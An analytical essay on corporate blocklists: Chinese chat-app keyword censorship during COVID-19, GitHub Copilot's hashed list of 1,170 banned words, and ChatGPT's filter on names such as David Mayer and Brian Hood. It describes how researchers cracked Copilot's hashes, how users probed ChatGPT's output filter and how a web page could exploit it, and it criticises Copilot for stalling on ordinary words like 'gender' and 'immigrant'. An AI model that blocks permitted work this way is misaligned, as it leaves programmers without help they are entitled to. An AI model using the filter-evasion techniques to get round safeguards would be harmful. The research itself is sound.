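Apple, which engraves customers' messages on its devices but refuses certain words, also seems to have copied from other blocklists. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) reports that Apple's list included ten names with the surname Zhang, most of no obvious significance, that also appeared on a list used to censor a Chinese company's products. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) says the resemblance between Apple's list and many others cannot be a coincidence. Apple also blocked some political terms for customers in Taiwan,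 where the researchers knew of no legal justification for it.

Copying a list makes its history harder to trace. Somebody may have added those ten names after an incident, but Apple had no incident of its own. Rules that went beyond the law in Taiwan could also be mistaken for an effort to protect Apple's image, when the company may not have known what was on the list.

### Forty-five words about an unknown pneumonia

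On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, and seven other people warned WeChat groups about a new illness that resembled SARS, which had spread from southern China in 2003. The same day, according to a leaked document, the city's health commission forbade medical workers to release any information about the outbreak. The commission issued its first public notice on 31 December, rejecting speculation that the illness passed between people.

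YY added 45 keywords about the illness on the day of that notice. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* lists "unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "Wuhan seafood market", "SARS variation", "P4 virus lab" and the name of the health commission among them. China did not confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January 2020.

Citizen Lab infers that the government was already putting pressure on social media companies. That is likely, but the date alone doesn't prove it. The Wuhan order was addressed to medical workers, and YY is based in Guangzhou. The earliest known central directive on the outbreak dates from 2 January, according to China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, January 4, 2020* (2020), part of a collection of leaked orders to the media. YY may have received an earlier order that never leaked. Or its staff may have seen users discussing a possible return of SARS and acted without being told.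 Phrases such as "SARS variation" and "P4 virus lab" sound more like users' speculation than an official instruction.

In either case YY was not reacting to a public outcry, though it may have been trying to prevent embarrassment it anticipated. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China*, followed 52,268 randomly chosen Weibo accounts and found little attention to the outbreak before 20 January.

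On 10 February YY removed five of the keywords: "virus infected", "epidemic", "pneumonia patient", "Wuhan pneumonia epidemic" and "atypical pneumonia". Citizen Lab suggests that they were too broad and were disrupting ordinary conversations. It notes that they were shorter than the keywords that stayed, averaging 4.29 characters against 5.9, though the five it lists actually average 4.6. By then the whole country was talking about the epidemic, and an app that dropped every message containing "pneumonia patient" would have been hard to use. YY seems to have removed the keywords more to keep the app usable than to let people discuss the disease.

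### Testing WeChat from outside

WeChat, China's most popular chat app, is owned by Tencent and had more than a billion monthly users. Its blocklist was stored on Tencent's servers. If a message broke a rule, Tencent did not deliver it and showed no error to the sender or the recipient.

WeChat blocked messages using keyword combinations. Some had a single part, such as "Xi Jinping goes to Wuhan", and worked like any string filter. Most of the published examples had several parts, and WeChat blocked a message only if it contained all of them, in any order and however far apart. For instance, a message could contain "Xi Jinping" or "epidemic spread", but not both.

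Keyword combinations let a company block a subject without banning the ordinary words people use to discuss it. They also affect long messages most, because a pasted news article is much more likely than a one-line chat to contain all of "epidemic", "pneumonia", "Xi Jinping" and "central".

Citizen Lab took advantage of this by testing whole articles. Its script collected stories from the front pages of news sites in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and sent the text of each one to a WeChat group from an account registered to a Canadian phone number. The script then checked whether the message reached an account registered to a mainland Chinese number, because WeChat applied these rules to accounts registered in China. A second Canadian account brought the group to the three-member minimum. When an article failed to arrive, the script cut the text down to the fewest characters that still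 triggered the block.

Between 1 January and 15 February 2020 this method found 516 blocked combinations about the coronavirus. The researchers sorted them by subject.

| Subject | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Central leaders | 192 |
| Criticism of officials or their policies | 54 |
| Neutral references to known policies | 51 |
| Foreign policy and international relations | 33 |
| Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau | 99 |
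| Speculation or unconfirmed information | 38 |
| Facts about the disease | 23 |
| Li Wenliang | 19 |
| Petitions and mobilisation | 7 |

The researchers found 132 of the combinations in January and 384 in the first half of February. WeChat probably tightened its rules. On 5 February China's internet regulator threatened to punish platforms for "spreading fear" about the virus and said it would inspect Tencent and two other companies. But news sites were publishing far more about the virus by then, so the script had more relevant text to try. The script recorded only the date it found each block, and WeChat may have added some of the February combinations weeks earlier.

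The choice of articles also affects the table. The script downloaded more articles from Chinese state media than from other sources, which would yield many neutral phrases and fewer angry ones. Only seven combinations are about petitions, perhaps just because newspapers seldom print petitions.

### Rumours, reputations and orders

The government said it controlled information because rumours cause panic. False reports during an epidemic can hurt people, and some directives clearly addressed this risk. The media order of 4 January told journalists to prevent fake news from setting off "mass panic". ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China’s Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor the Coronavirus*, written with The New York Times, describes another directive that kept "incurable" and "fatal" out of headlines to avoid panic. WeChat reportedly also worked with the World Health Organization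 on a feed of accurate information in Chinese.

The blocklist fits this reason poorly. Only 38 of the 516 combinations concerned speculation, and the 23 about medical facts came mostly from articles that anyone in mainland China could read. Officials' private assessment was also closer to the alarming messages than to their public statements. By mid-January top officials had concluded that they were probably facing a pandemic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn’t warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), which draws on internal documents obtained by the Associated Press.

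One blocked combination is especially hard to explain as rumour control, because its words came from an official government briefing. On 3 February a foreign ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said that China had notified the United States about the epidemic 30 times since 3 January. Two days later Citizen Lab found that WeChat was blocking the combination of "since January 3", "30 times notified the US" and "epidemic information". The statement revealed that China had been briefing the United States for more than two weeks before it told its own citizens how serious the outbreak was.

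WeChat also blocked mockery. On 28 January Xi told the head of the World Health Organization that he was "personally" directing the response. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020) reports that the state news agency altered part of the quotation, and that by 3 February WeChat was blocking "himself" in combination with either "emperor" or "someone", a code word for Xi. Jokes about Xi's wording did not help the virus spread. These entries nearly pass the mockery test, but the jokes were aimed at Xi, not at the company that blocked them.

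Embarrassment does not explain every blocked term. WeChat also blocked the combination of "epidemic", "Chairman Xi" and "unity", which sounds like praise, and a phrase about the Philippine president's office thanking China for a donation. Blocking compliments does not protect a government's reputation. Citizen Lab suggests that companies over-censored to avoid reprimands, and this explains the neutral and flattering entries better than harm or embarrassment does.

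Documents that ProPublica obtained show how the internet regulator's office in Hangzhou reprimanded local websites. It gave each site 100 points at the start of a quarter and deducted points for poor policing of posts and comments. In the first quarter of 2020, two sites lost 10 points each for publishing illegal information about the epidemic, while a government portal gained two for helping to guide opinion. ProPublica did not report any site losing points for blocking too much. Under this system, a cautious employee would block anything that mentioned the president and the virus together, regardless of what it said.

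Tencent is not in Hangzhou, and the score sheet is only one example of how regulators treated platforms, but the same division of motives probably applied to WeChat. Tencent was avoiding liability, so it blocked what it guessed would displease officials. Those officials cared about their image. One directive quoted by ProPublica told the media not to give "the false impression that our fight against the epidemic relies on foreign donations". Another asked offices to watch an outbreak in a prison because it could easily attract attention abroad.

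Citizen Lab kept testing until the end of May and found 2,174 blocked combinations in total. Their subjects changed with the news. In April WeChat was blocking references to the Chinese ambassador to France, whose embassy had accused French care-home staff of abandoning residents to die. In May American senators proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after Li Wenliang, and WeChat blocked the proposed name. Neither item could have misled a reader about the disease.

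### How blocking information can cause harm

Blocking medical information during an epidemic can do more harm than blocking harmless jokes, because people who miss the information may fall ill. WeChat blocked messages that contained both "US Centers for Disease Control" and "coronavirus", so a user who cited the agency's advice on the virus might never learn that the message had not been delivered. It also blocked keyword combinations about human-to-human transmission and about wearing masks in Macau. Chinese doctors increasingly used WeChat to exchange professional knowledge, which made these blocks more dangerous than they would have been on a karaoke app.

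News coverage did little to make up for this in the early weeks. *What Caused the Outbreak of COVID-19 in China* searched Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for media reports on "Wuhan pneumonia" and found very few from the first 19 days of January. Private messages were therefore one of the few ways a warning could spread.

A judge writing on the social media account of China's Supreme People's Court criticised the treatment of the people who had warned others. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court* quotes the judge as saying that it might have been "a fortunate thing" if the public had believed them, put on masks and avoided the wild animal market. The messages were wrong in some details, but even a false belief that SARS had returned would have led people to take sensible precautions. The judge's article was not a ruling, as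 Quartz points out, but it shows that the case against this kind of rumour control was respectable inside China at the time.

How much harm the blocklists did is unknown. Zhu and colleagues say that low attention to the outbreak in early January may have been a missed chance to contain it, and they could not rule out censorship as a cause of the low attention. They detected only eight censored posts in their sample, but their system could not detect posts that Weibo had blocked before publication. The government's silence may have mattered much more than any blocked keyword, since people who had never heard of the disease could not post about it. In CPJ's *Q&A* (2020), an interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists, Citizen Lab researcher Lotus Ruan said her team had not measured China's ability to control the virus and had no data on whether the blocks encouraged misinformation.

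### Codes and homophones

Users tried to get round the filters, as they had on TOM-Skype, and the companies again added the workarounds they noticed to their blocklists. One blocked term, "virus of officialdom", replaces a character in the Chinese word for coronavirus with one that sounds the same. In May 2019, YY added a variant of "VI IV", an old code for the Tiananmen killings, written without the space and with the Chinese character for "event" attached.

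A homophone is easy to block once someone has spotted it, because few people type it for any other reason, but an ordinary word used as code is harder. Blocking "someone" outright would have stopped a huge number of innocent messages, which is presumably why WeChat blocked it only in combination with "himself". Even this combination must have blocked many messages that were not about Xi.

CPJ reports that in March 2020 WeChat users passed around an interview with a Wuhan doctor as an audio recording, in Korean translation and in code. China Heritage's *Viral Alarm* describes people reposting a deleted article in emoji, Morse code, braille and ancient Chinese script. A list of Chinese words cannot catch a text in Morse code, but most readers cannot understand it either, so much of the public missed the information even when a post evaded the list.

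## GitHub Copilot's list of 1,170 banned words, 2021

In the summer of 2021, a computer scientist in New York recovered GitHub Copilot's blocklist from files on the user's own computer, much as researchers had done with TOM-Skype's lists ten years earlier. Copilot is an autocomplete tool for programmers made by GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. As a programmer types, Copilot sends the surrounding code to a language model and displays the model's prediction of what comes next. The model was then a version of Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. Copilot opened to a limited group of testers on 29 June 2021, and GitHub (2023) dates its general release to June 2022.

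Programmers installed Copilot as an extension to their code editor, and the extension contained a list of 1,170 banned words. If one of them appeared in the user's code or in a suggestion, Copilot showed no suggestion. GitHub stored each word as a hash, a number calculated from the word's letters. The extension could hash any word in a file and look for the result in the list, but anyone who opened the list saw only numbers. The list included many slurs, and hashing hid them along with the other banned words.

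### Guessing the words

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an assistant professor at New York University, had already found with colleagues that Copilot tended to suggest insecure code. In August 2021 he adapted a password-guessing program to guess the words behind the list's hashes (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021, *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*). His code shows exactly how each hash is calculated, starting from 352,960,512. For each letter, it multiplies the running total by 33 and combines the result with the letter's character code using XOR, an operation that flips some of the bits. It then keeps only the last 32 bits.

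Nobody can work out a word from its hash alone, because there are far more possible strings of letters than the roughly 4.3 billion possible hashes. Guesses can still be tested by hashing them and comparing the results with the 1,170 numbers on the list. A wrong guess matches one of those numbers by accident only about once in 3.7 million tries, so a known slur or ordinary dictionary word that matches is almost certainly the banned word.

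Words that aren't in any dictionary take more work to recover from their hashes. A home computer can try all of the roughly 320 million strings of up to six letters in seconds. There are 3.7 quadrillion strings of eleven letters, and Dolan-Gavitt, who posts code as moyix, wrote a program that divided them among some 65,000 parallel threads on a graphics card. On 2 September 2021, a commenter on that program reported doing the same job in about a minute on an ordinary processor. The commenter's method hashed the possible beginnings of the word forwards from the starting number, undid the steps for the possible endings backwards from the target, and looked for a number that appeared in both sets of results.

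Long words are hard to identify because each hash matches about 850,000 eleven-letter strings. Nearly all are gibberish, so someone has to pick out the one that a company might plausibly ban. Dolan-Gavitt eventually identified 1,168 of the 1,170 entries, though identifying the longest ones must have been partly a matter of judgement.

### Slurs, countries and "man"

Much of the list consisted of slurs, but it also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal", "socialist", "man" and "woman". According to NYU's *Banned*, Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries looked more like attempts to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text. Altruism aside, he said, nobody wants to be the subject of "the next viral thread about AI gone awry". He doubted that regulation had prompted the list, though a wish to avoid future regulation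 might have.

GitHub still had good reason to be careful. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper introducing Codex, reported that users could prompt the model into writing racist and denigratory comments in code, and suggested filtering its output as one remedy. The paper came out in July, within weeks of Copilot's launch, so OpenAI knew about this risk before the public had much time to discover it. The slurs therefore look like a precaution, and most were probably not added reactively.

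The political words are harder to justify as protection. A menu of the world's countries contains "Israel", and "man" is also a standard command for reading a computer's manuals. Blocking these words inconvenienced programmers and spared them an insult only in the rare case where the model would have added one. A nasty completion after any of them would have made an embarrassing screenshot for GitHub, but it would also have upset the person who saw it. A filter that matches single words cannot block a nasty sentence about Palestine without also blocking a country menu. GitHub may have accepted a lot of over-blocking in a test version.

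Biased code is a better test of whether the blocklist tracked harm or embarrassment, because it could do more damage than a rude comment if a hospital or a bank ran it, but is much less likely to go viral. The OpenAI researchers also found that the structure of Codex's code could reflect stereotypes about gender, race and class. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) gives an example in which Codex wrote code that treated Asian people as sick. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) tested models on tasks where bias was a risk and found gender bias in 38.92% of GPT-4's code.

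A word list does little about bias in generated code. It can stop Copilot from completing a line that contains "woman", but it cannot detect a function that scores women lower. This looks like a failure of the quiet-harm test, since GitHub's partner had described the problem in print, but nobody had a ready-made fix. In 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* still described the systematic evaluation of such bias as underexplored. GitHub may have blocked words because it knew how to do that.

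### The Quake function

One entry, "q rsqrt", was neither offensive nor political. It comes from Q_rsqrt, the name of a function in the 1999 video game Quake III. The function quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number, using a trick so odd that one of the game's programmers wrote "What the fuck" beside it. Programmers have passed the code around for years.

In early July 2021 Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer, was trying out Copilot when it produced this function, and he posted a recording on Twitter. Wired (2021) reported on 13 July that Copilot had copied the copyrighted code verbatim, including the profanity. Other programmers were already worried about their own work. When one of them, Leonora Tindall, asked whether Copilot's training data included her code, GitHub's support staff replied that it included all public code on the site (SD Times, 2021).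 Then Dolan-Gavitt found the function's name on the list of banned words.

The recording suggests that "q rsqrt" was not yet on the list, because the filter checked both the user's code and the suggestions, and Copilot should otherwise have shown Ronacher nothing. Dolan-Gavitt's cracking program, which he dates to August, uses "qrsqrt" as one of its test words, so GitHub probably added the name within about two months of the recording. A copy of the extension from June with a list that lacked the entry would be stronger evidence. GitHub may instead have introduced the whole filter after the recording, perhaps with the name already on the list. Even then, the entry would be hard to explain except as a reaction to Ronacher's post, because there is no other obvious reason to put the name of a square-root function on a list of offensive words.

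GitHub already knew that Copilot copied code. On 30 June, the day after the launch, GitHub (2021) published a study of 453,780 suggestions that Copilot had made to its own and Microsoft's staff. An automatic search found 473 that shared a sequence of at least 60 words or symbols with the training data. The researcher then removed near-duplicates, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and routine ways of doing common tasks. This left 41 cases of real copying, or about one for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. Most of the 41 appeared in more than a hundred files of public code, and one came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class.

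Copying can hurt authors who get no credit and programmers who unknowingly put someone else's licensed code into their own product. The Quake function is about the least dangerous example for these programmers, since so many of them would recognise it. An obscure function is riskier because nobody notices the copying. Blocking "q rsqrt" did nothing about obscure functions, and even the Quake code would have passed the filter under another name. But the block did stop people from repeating Ronacher's demonstration, which by then anyone with access to Copilot could try.

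This is strong evidence of embarrassment, stronger than the political words provide, because the rule came after the publicity and covered only what had been publicised. Liability could also have played a part, since the code's owner might have sued. But a company worried about lawsuits had the same reason to block the other recitations, and no other function's name is known to have been on the list.

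In GitHub's defence, it had already proposed a general solution in its study, which was to run the search for copied code inside Copilot and tell users where a suggestion came from. This was planned but not yet part of the test version. Banning one name would have been a quick stopgap while engineers built that solution, and they did build one. GitHub later offered customers a filter that blocks suggestions of more than about 150 characters if they match public code. It applies to famous and obscure code alike, although a copy with enough small changes would presumably escape it.

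The general filter tracks liability more closely than harm. It is optional, and GitHub gives business customers legal protection only if they turn it on. A customer's choice to leave it off does not reduce the harm to an author whose work is used without credit.

### Completions that stopped at "gender"

GitHub seems to have removed the list from users' computers fairly soon. *copilot internals*, in which the programmer thakkarparth007 took apart version 1.57 of the extension, describes two checks that Copilot made before showing a suggestion. One discarded repetitive text and the other anything the user had already typed. Neither looked for banned words. This is weak evidence, because he was mainly interested in how Copilot builds its prompts and could have overlooked a filter. But he mentions a GitHub server that handled suggestions on their way from the model, and a word filter would work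 just as well there.

Moving the list would not have ended the blocking. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user complained that Copilot stopped completing code that contained words such as "gender" or "sex". He filed it as a bug because the behaviour was undocumented, and guessed that GitHub was embarrassed by what a model trained on biased data might output. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were basic categories in their software and had nothing to do with politics. None of the replies explains the rule.

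Complaints like this could come from coincidence, since autocomplete often stalls for no clear reason. A developer writing as zibowangkangyu ran a better test in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*. He made a small table of facts about Canadian cities and let Copilot write a function to look up each column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education. It stalled in three places in the function for the percentage of immigrants, each just before the word "immigrant" was due, and it did the same with "transgender". To test whether it stalled because people rarely write code about those subjects, he added a column for the percentage of data scientists, which is surely rarer still, and Copilot completed that function without trouble.

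It was one person's session with no repeats, but the control makes a word filter by far the most likely explanation. Other developers reported that Copilot stopped at "trans_", a natural prefix for transaction data, as a string filter would. Some users objected that Copilot wrote scripts about gender for them without trouble, but at least some of them were using its chat feature, which is separate from the autocomplete. If both observations are right, the rule depended on the product, not the subject. The chat feature was no less public than the autocomplete, so the difference doesn't fit the embarrassment account very well. An old filter that nobody had revisited would explain it better.

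It is unknown whether this block used the 2021 list, moved to a new machine. That list included "man" and "woman", and it would have been natural for GitHub to carry it over, but outsiders could no longer download it and check. Whatever its origin, the block's drawbacks fell partly on the people it might have been meant to protect. The developer with the table of cities accepted that a company might want safeguards on such topics, but he worried that AI would give less help with software for immigrants or transgender people because filters treated the subject as risky.

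GitHub may also have blocked words after complaints that never became public, since an archived page shows that by December 2022 it was asking users to report offensive output.

The code on the user's side has since become much easier to inspect, because Microsoft released the source code of Copilot's chat extension in June 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat* that the autocomplete was still closed at that point. Microsoft planned to move it into the open-source extension over the following months.

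In 2026, GitHub describes the rules on its servers only in general terms. Its *Application card* for the autocomplete describes filters that scan both the user's code and the suggestions for harmful, offensive or insecure content, and a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests that may breach GitHub's content policies. It lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm among the risks that GitHub tests for. According to the card, the check for copied code can now either block a match or show its source and licence, much as the 2021 study proposed. The card names no blocked words, so a programmer whose completions stop at "gender" today would have to try other words until one works, as the developer with the Canadian cities did.

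## The names ChatGPT would not say, 2023 to 2024

ChatGPT's users got an error message, whereas Copilot's users could only infer a filter from missing suggestions. When users asked "Who is David Mayer?" in late November 2024, ChatGPT began an answer, deleted it and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). Reddit users began asking about the name on 26 November. Within about a week, people had found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

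### Why this was a filter on replies

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that one user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and that the chat failed in the same way. The request didn't contain the name, so the filter must have been checking what ChatGPT wrote.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the names consistently triggered the error in ChatGPT, whatever the context, but had no effect in the API or on OpenAI's test site for developers. A trained refusal would probably have varied in wording, and it would also have appeared in the API.

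The filter also blocked the name regardless of whom it referred to. ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild", a British film producer whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild. In a forum discussion, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, one user asked ChatGPT about Akhmed Chatayev, a Chechen militant said to have used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT wrote about Chatayev and produced the error only when the user asked for his aliases. Others in the discussion thought the name was unlikely to be a "glitch token", a fragment of text that a model handles erratically because it was rare in the training data. They argued that "David Mayer" is common online and that known glitch tokens had never caused this error.

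Such a literal filter is easy to exploit. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might be able to stop ChatGPT from reading a page by adding one of the names to it.

### Six names and their likely triggers

OpenAI has not explained why it blocked any particular name, so the link between a complaint and a block is usually an inference, even when the complaint is well documented.

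| Name | Known or suspected trigger | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threat to sue over a false claim that he went to prison for bribery, 2023 | Documented; Hood himself connects the error with his complaint |
| Jonathan Turley, American law professor | Newspaper column about a false harassment claim, April 2023 | Complaint documented, link inferred |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection lawyer | Post about making OpenAI delete his data, 2023 | Post documented, link inferred |
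| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | None known | Guesswork |
| David Faber, American news anchor | None known; possibly a privacy request | Guesswork |
| David Mayer, identity uncertain | None known | OpenAI called the block a mistake |

Turley's complaint began when another law professor, Eugene Volokh, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment at American law schools. According to *Defamed by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2023), ChatGPT accused Turley of harassing a student on a trip to Alaska that never took place, placed him at a university where he had never taught, and quoted a Washington Post article that did not exist. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the claim.

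Scorza had posted on Twitter about using the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to have his data removed from ChatGPT, as Techdirt notes. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) also lists him among the four board members of Italy's data protection authority. The authority had briefly banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because it gave out inaccurate personal data, according to Binns and Edwards's *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024).

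Zittrain studies internet governance and has lectured on the right to be forgotten, but he said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him. One theory was that OpenAI had blocked him and Turley because The New York Times cited their work in its copyright suit against the company. 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited in the suit and got no errors.

The list almost certainly included more than these six names. Binns and Edwards describe Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate who found in 2023 that ChatGPT was generating claims that he was dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data and reported that it put a filter on his name instead. In his 2025 column *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Rall says ChatGPT gave the same error for his name. He had written a Wall Street Journal article in 2023 titled "ChatGPT Libeled Me. Can I Sue?"

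People searching for blocked names tried those who had complained in public, so the list may look more like a response to publicity than it was. They would have found anyone who had made a private request only by chance. Such requests could explain why Faber was on the list, as well as the unidentified people on it with him and Zittrain.

### How Brian Hood's case ended

Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, when he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and the court cases that followed lasted nearly a decade. Fortune (2023) reports that he was not charged.

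By 2023 Hood was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, and members of the public began telling him that ChatGPT named him as one of the culprits. The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* gives his account of the dispute. ChatGPT's answers got many names, dates and places right but wrongly stated that he had been found guilty and spent 30 months in jail. His lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first step towards a defamation suit. OpenAI ignored it, then after several reminders sent a hostile reply that relied on a disclaimer about ChatGPT's accuracy.

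Hood also took his story to the press. On 5 April 2023, Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023) reported that he might sue unless OpenAI corrected the claims. OpenAI then corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when users asked about his past. About a month after the threat, a Techdirt reader noticed that Hood's name broke ChatGPT.

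Accounts differ on how Hood's case ended. Ars Technica says OpenAI resolved it in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements within Hood's 28-day deadline, and its reporter Benj Edwards later called this a settlement. Hood told The Courier that OpenAI "took no responsibility whatsoever" and that he dropped the case because going to court would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. He mentioned no agreement. Binns and Edwards say he dropped the case in February 2024.

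Hood's version is more credible. He was a party to the dispute, and if he had settled in April 2023 he would have had nothing to drop ten months later. Most likely OpenAI changed ChatGPT without any agreement, and Ars Technica took the change for a settlement. Hood said the changes limited the damages he could expect, which made a trial harder to justify. In *Test case tanks*, Wilding mentions two other obstacles: suing an American company from Australia, and proving that more than a few people had seen the false claim.

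### The release of David Mayer

OpenAI first responded to questions about David Mayer with a general statement that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". Techdirt found that ChatGPT could say the name again on Monday 2 December, six days after the questions on Reddit, although OpenAI still said on Tuesday that it was working on a fix. The other five names stayed blocked.

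It is unclear which David Mayer the tool flagged, or whether it flagged a particular one. De Rothschild said he had made no request. Another candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester whose name the Chechen militant had used. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) describes how the confusion disrupted his travel, finances and academic correspondence until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the block.

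In this case, publicity led OpenAI to unblock the name David Mayer. Users were mocking the block, and no one by that name was known to have complained, so OpenAI had little reason to keep it. Lifting the blocks on Hood's and Turley's names risked another false accusation against them.

### Liability, harm or embarrassment

The harm was real, since a false criminal record or harassment claim can cost someone a job. But a company trying to prevent this harm would also have looked for other people its chatbot was defaming. Turley wrote in his column that the answer naming him also accused two other law professors, apparently without basis. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to find them, though Turley did not name them and people outside the company might not know if it had.

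Liability explains this choice of names better, because legal responsibility for a false statement often depends on whether the company knows about it. Binns and Edwards discuss an English case, *Tamiz v Google*, in which the Court of Appeal held that Google could become a publisher of libellous material it hosted once someone had notified it. No court had settled how such rules apply to chatbots, but a cautious lawyer would still worry more about a false claim that had been reported to the company than about an unreported one. A company therefore has a strong reason to block the names of people who complain and little reason to search for others.

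Embarrassment could also explain the blocks on Hood, Turley and Rall, who all complained in the press. It doesn't explain the blocks on Faber or Zittrain, who had no public grievance against OpenAI, and it is a poor explanation for the one on Scorza. A privacy request is a better guess for all three, although Zittrain says he made none.

The strongest evidence against the idea that liability explains the blocks is the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) records that a Georgia court refused to dismiss his case in January 2024, yet ChatGPT still wrote his name normally when Ars Technica tried it. OpenAI blocked Turley's name even though he never sued and the company never contacted him. OpenAI may have left Walters's name unblocked because the false claim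 appeared when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. People who asked who Walters was might never have seen the claim, so blocking his name would have reduced OpenAI's risk very little.

The filter also didn't stop developers from using the API to build a product that repeated the claims about Hood or Turley, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of preventing harm. Contract terms that make users responsible for output don't explain why OpenAI treated the two products differently, because OpenAI argued in the Walters case that its terms did this for ChatGPT too. Complainants and journalists had found the false claims in ChatGPT, and OpenAI may have fixed only the product they were using.

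In ChatGPT, the filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not get help sorting a class list. But a false story that identified Hood only as the mayor of Hepburn Shire would have got past a filter that matched only his exact name. The filter reacted only to a name, whereas the refusals citing legal risk that researchers recorded in OpenAI and DeepSeek models in the summer of 2025 at least concerned what a user was asking for.

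The block could also hurt the person it was supposed to protect. It removed the false claim that Hood had gone to prison, but also the fact that he had exposed the bribery. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, described the choice as "Capone or Casper, gangster or a ghost". Rall asked Grok, Elon Musk's rival chatbot, whether the block might hurt his career. Its answer was that new readers, especially younger ones, might find nothing about him and assume he was obscure.

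### The case for a quick block

OpenAI had no easy way to remove a false story from its model. ChatGPT's wording is partly random and people can phrase a question in endless ways, so testing could never show that the story was gone. Binns and Edwards review the options. Retraining a model without the offending data works but is expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular documents without full retraining, but they make the model worse at other tasks, and well-known people are harder to remove because more documents mention them. Researchers can also edit single facts inside a model, and the correction can hold when the question is reworded, but this too can damage other answers.

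OpenAI's response in the spring of 2023 has a good defence. A string filter takes effect at once and reliably stops any sentence containing the full name. For a man whom ChatGPT was calling a convicted criminal, a month of no answers about him was better than another month of false ones.

This is a much weaker defence of keeping the block. Hood says OpenAI had already corrected the newer version of ChatGPT, yet his name still caused an error in December 2024. By then ChatGPT could also search the web, so it might have been able to check its claims about him against news reports. Binns and Edwards warn that models can still misread the sources they retrieve, so OpenAI may not have trusted this check enough to remove the block. It may also have had no routine for reviewing old entries. Either way, removing a name carried a legal risk for OpenAI, while most of the harm from keeping it fell on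 other people.

### Later tests and lawsuits

The block on Turley was still in place in April 2025, when the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about him several times and got the same error. The group saw this as political bias because ChatGPT answered questions about Nina Jankowicz, a former government official whom Turley had criticised. Jankowicz is a poor comparison because she was not known to have complained that ChatGPT defamed her. The other blocked names also had no obvious politics in common. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the filter in late 2026.

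Walters lost his case on 19 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first to claim that a chatbot produced defamatory content. The judge found that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the false summary. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) says the court considered how a reasonable reader in that journalist's position would have understood it. The decision does not rule out a claim by someone whose employer or neighbours did believe ChatGPT.

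Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* counts only a handful of reported AI defamation cases, most of them settled or unresolved. In one, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A name filter would be a clumsy remedy. Blocking "Jeffery Battle" would leave accurate information about the terrorist available, but it would also hide information about the technologist, and anyone who misspelled his first name could still get the terrorist's criminal record.

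The Walters ruling gave OpenAI some reassurance about American lawsuits, but a Georgia trial court has no authority over Australian defamation law or European privacy regulators. Winning the case would therefore have given OpenAI little legal reason to unblock Hood's or Scorza's name.

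## Words blocked by Microsoft and Midjourney, 2023 to 2026

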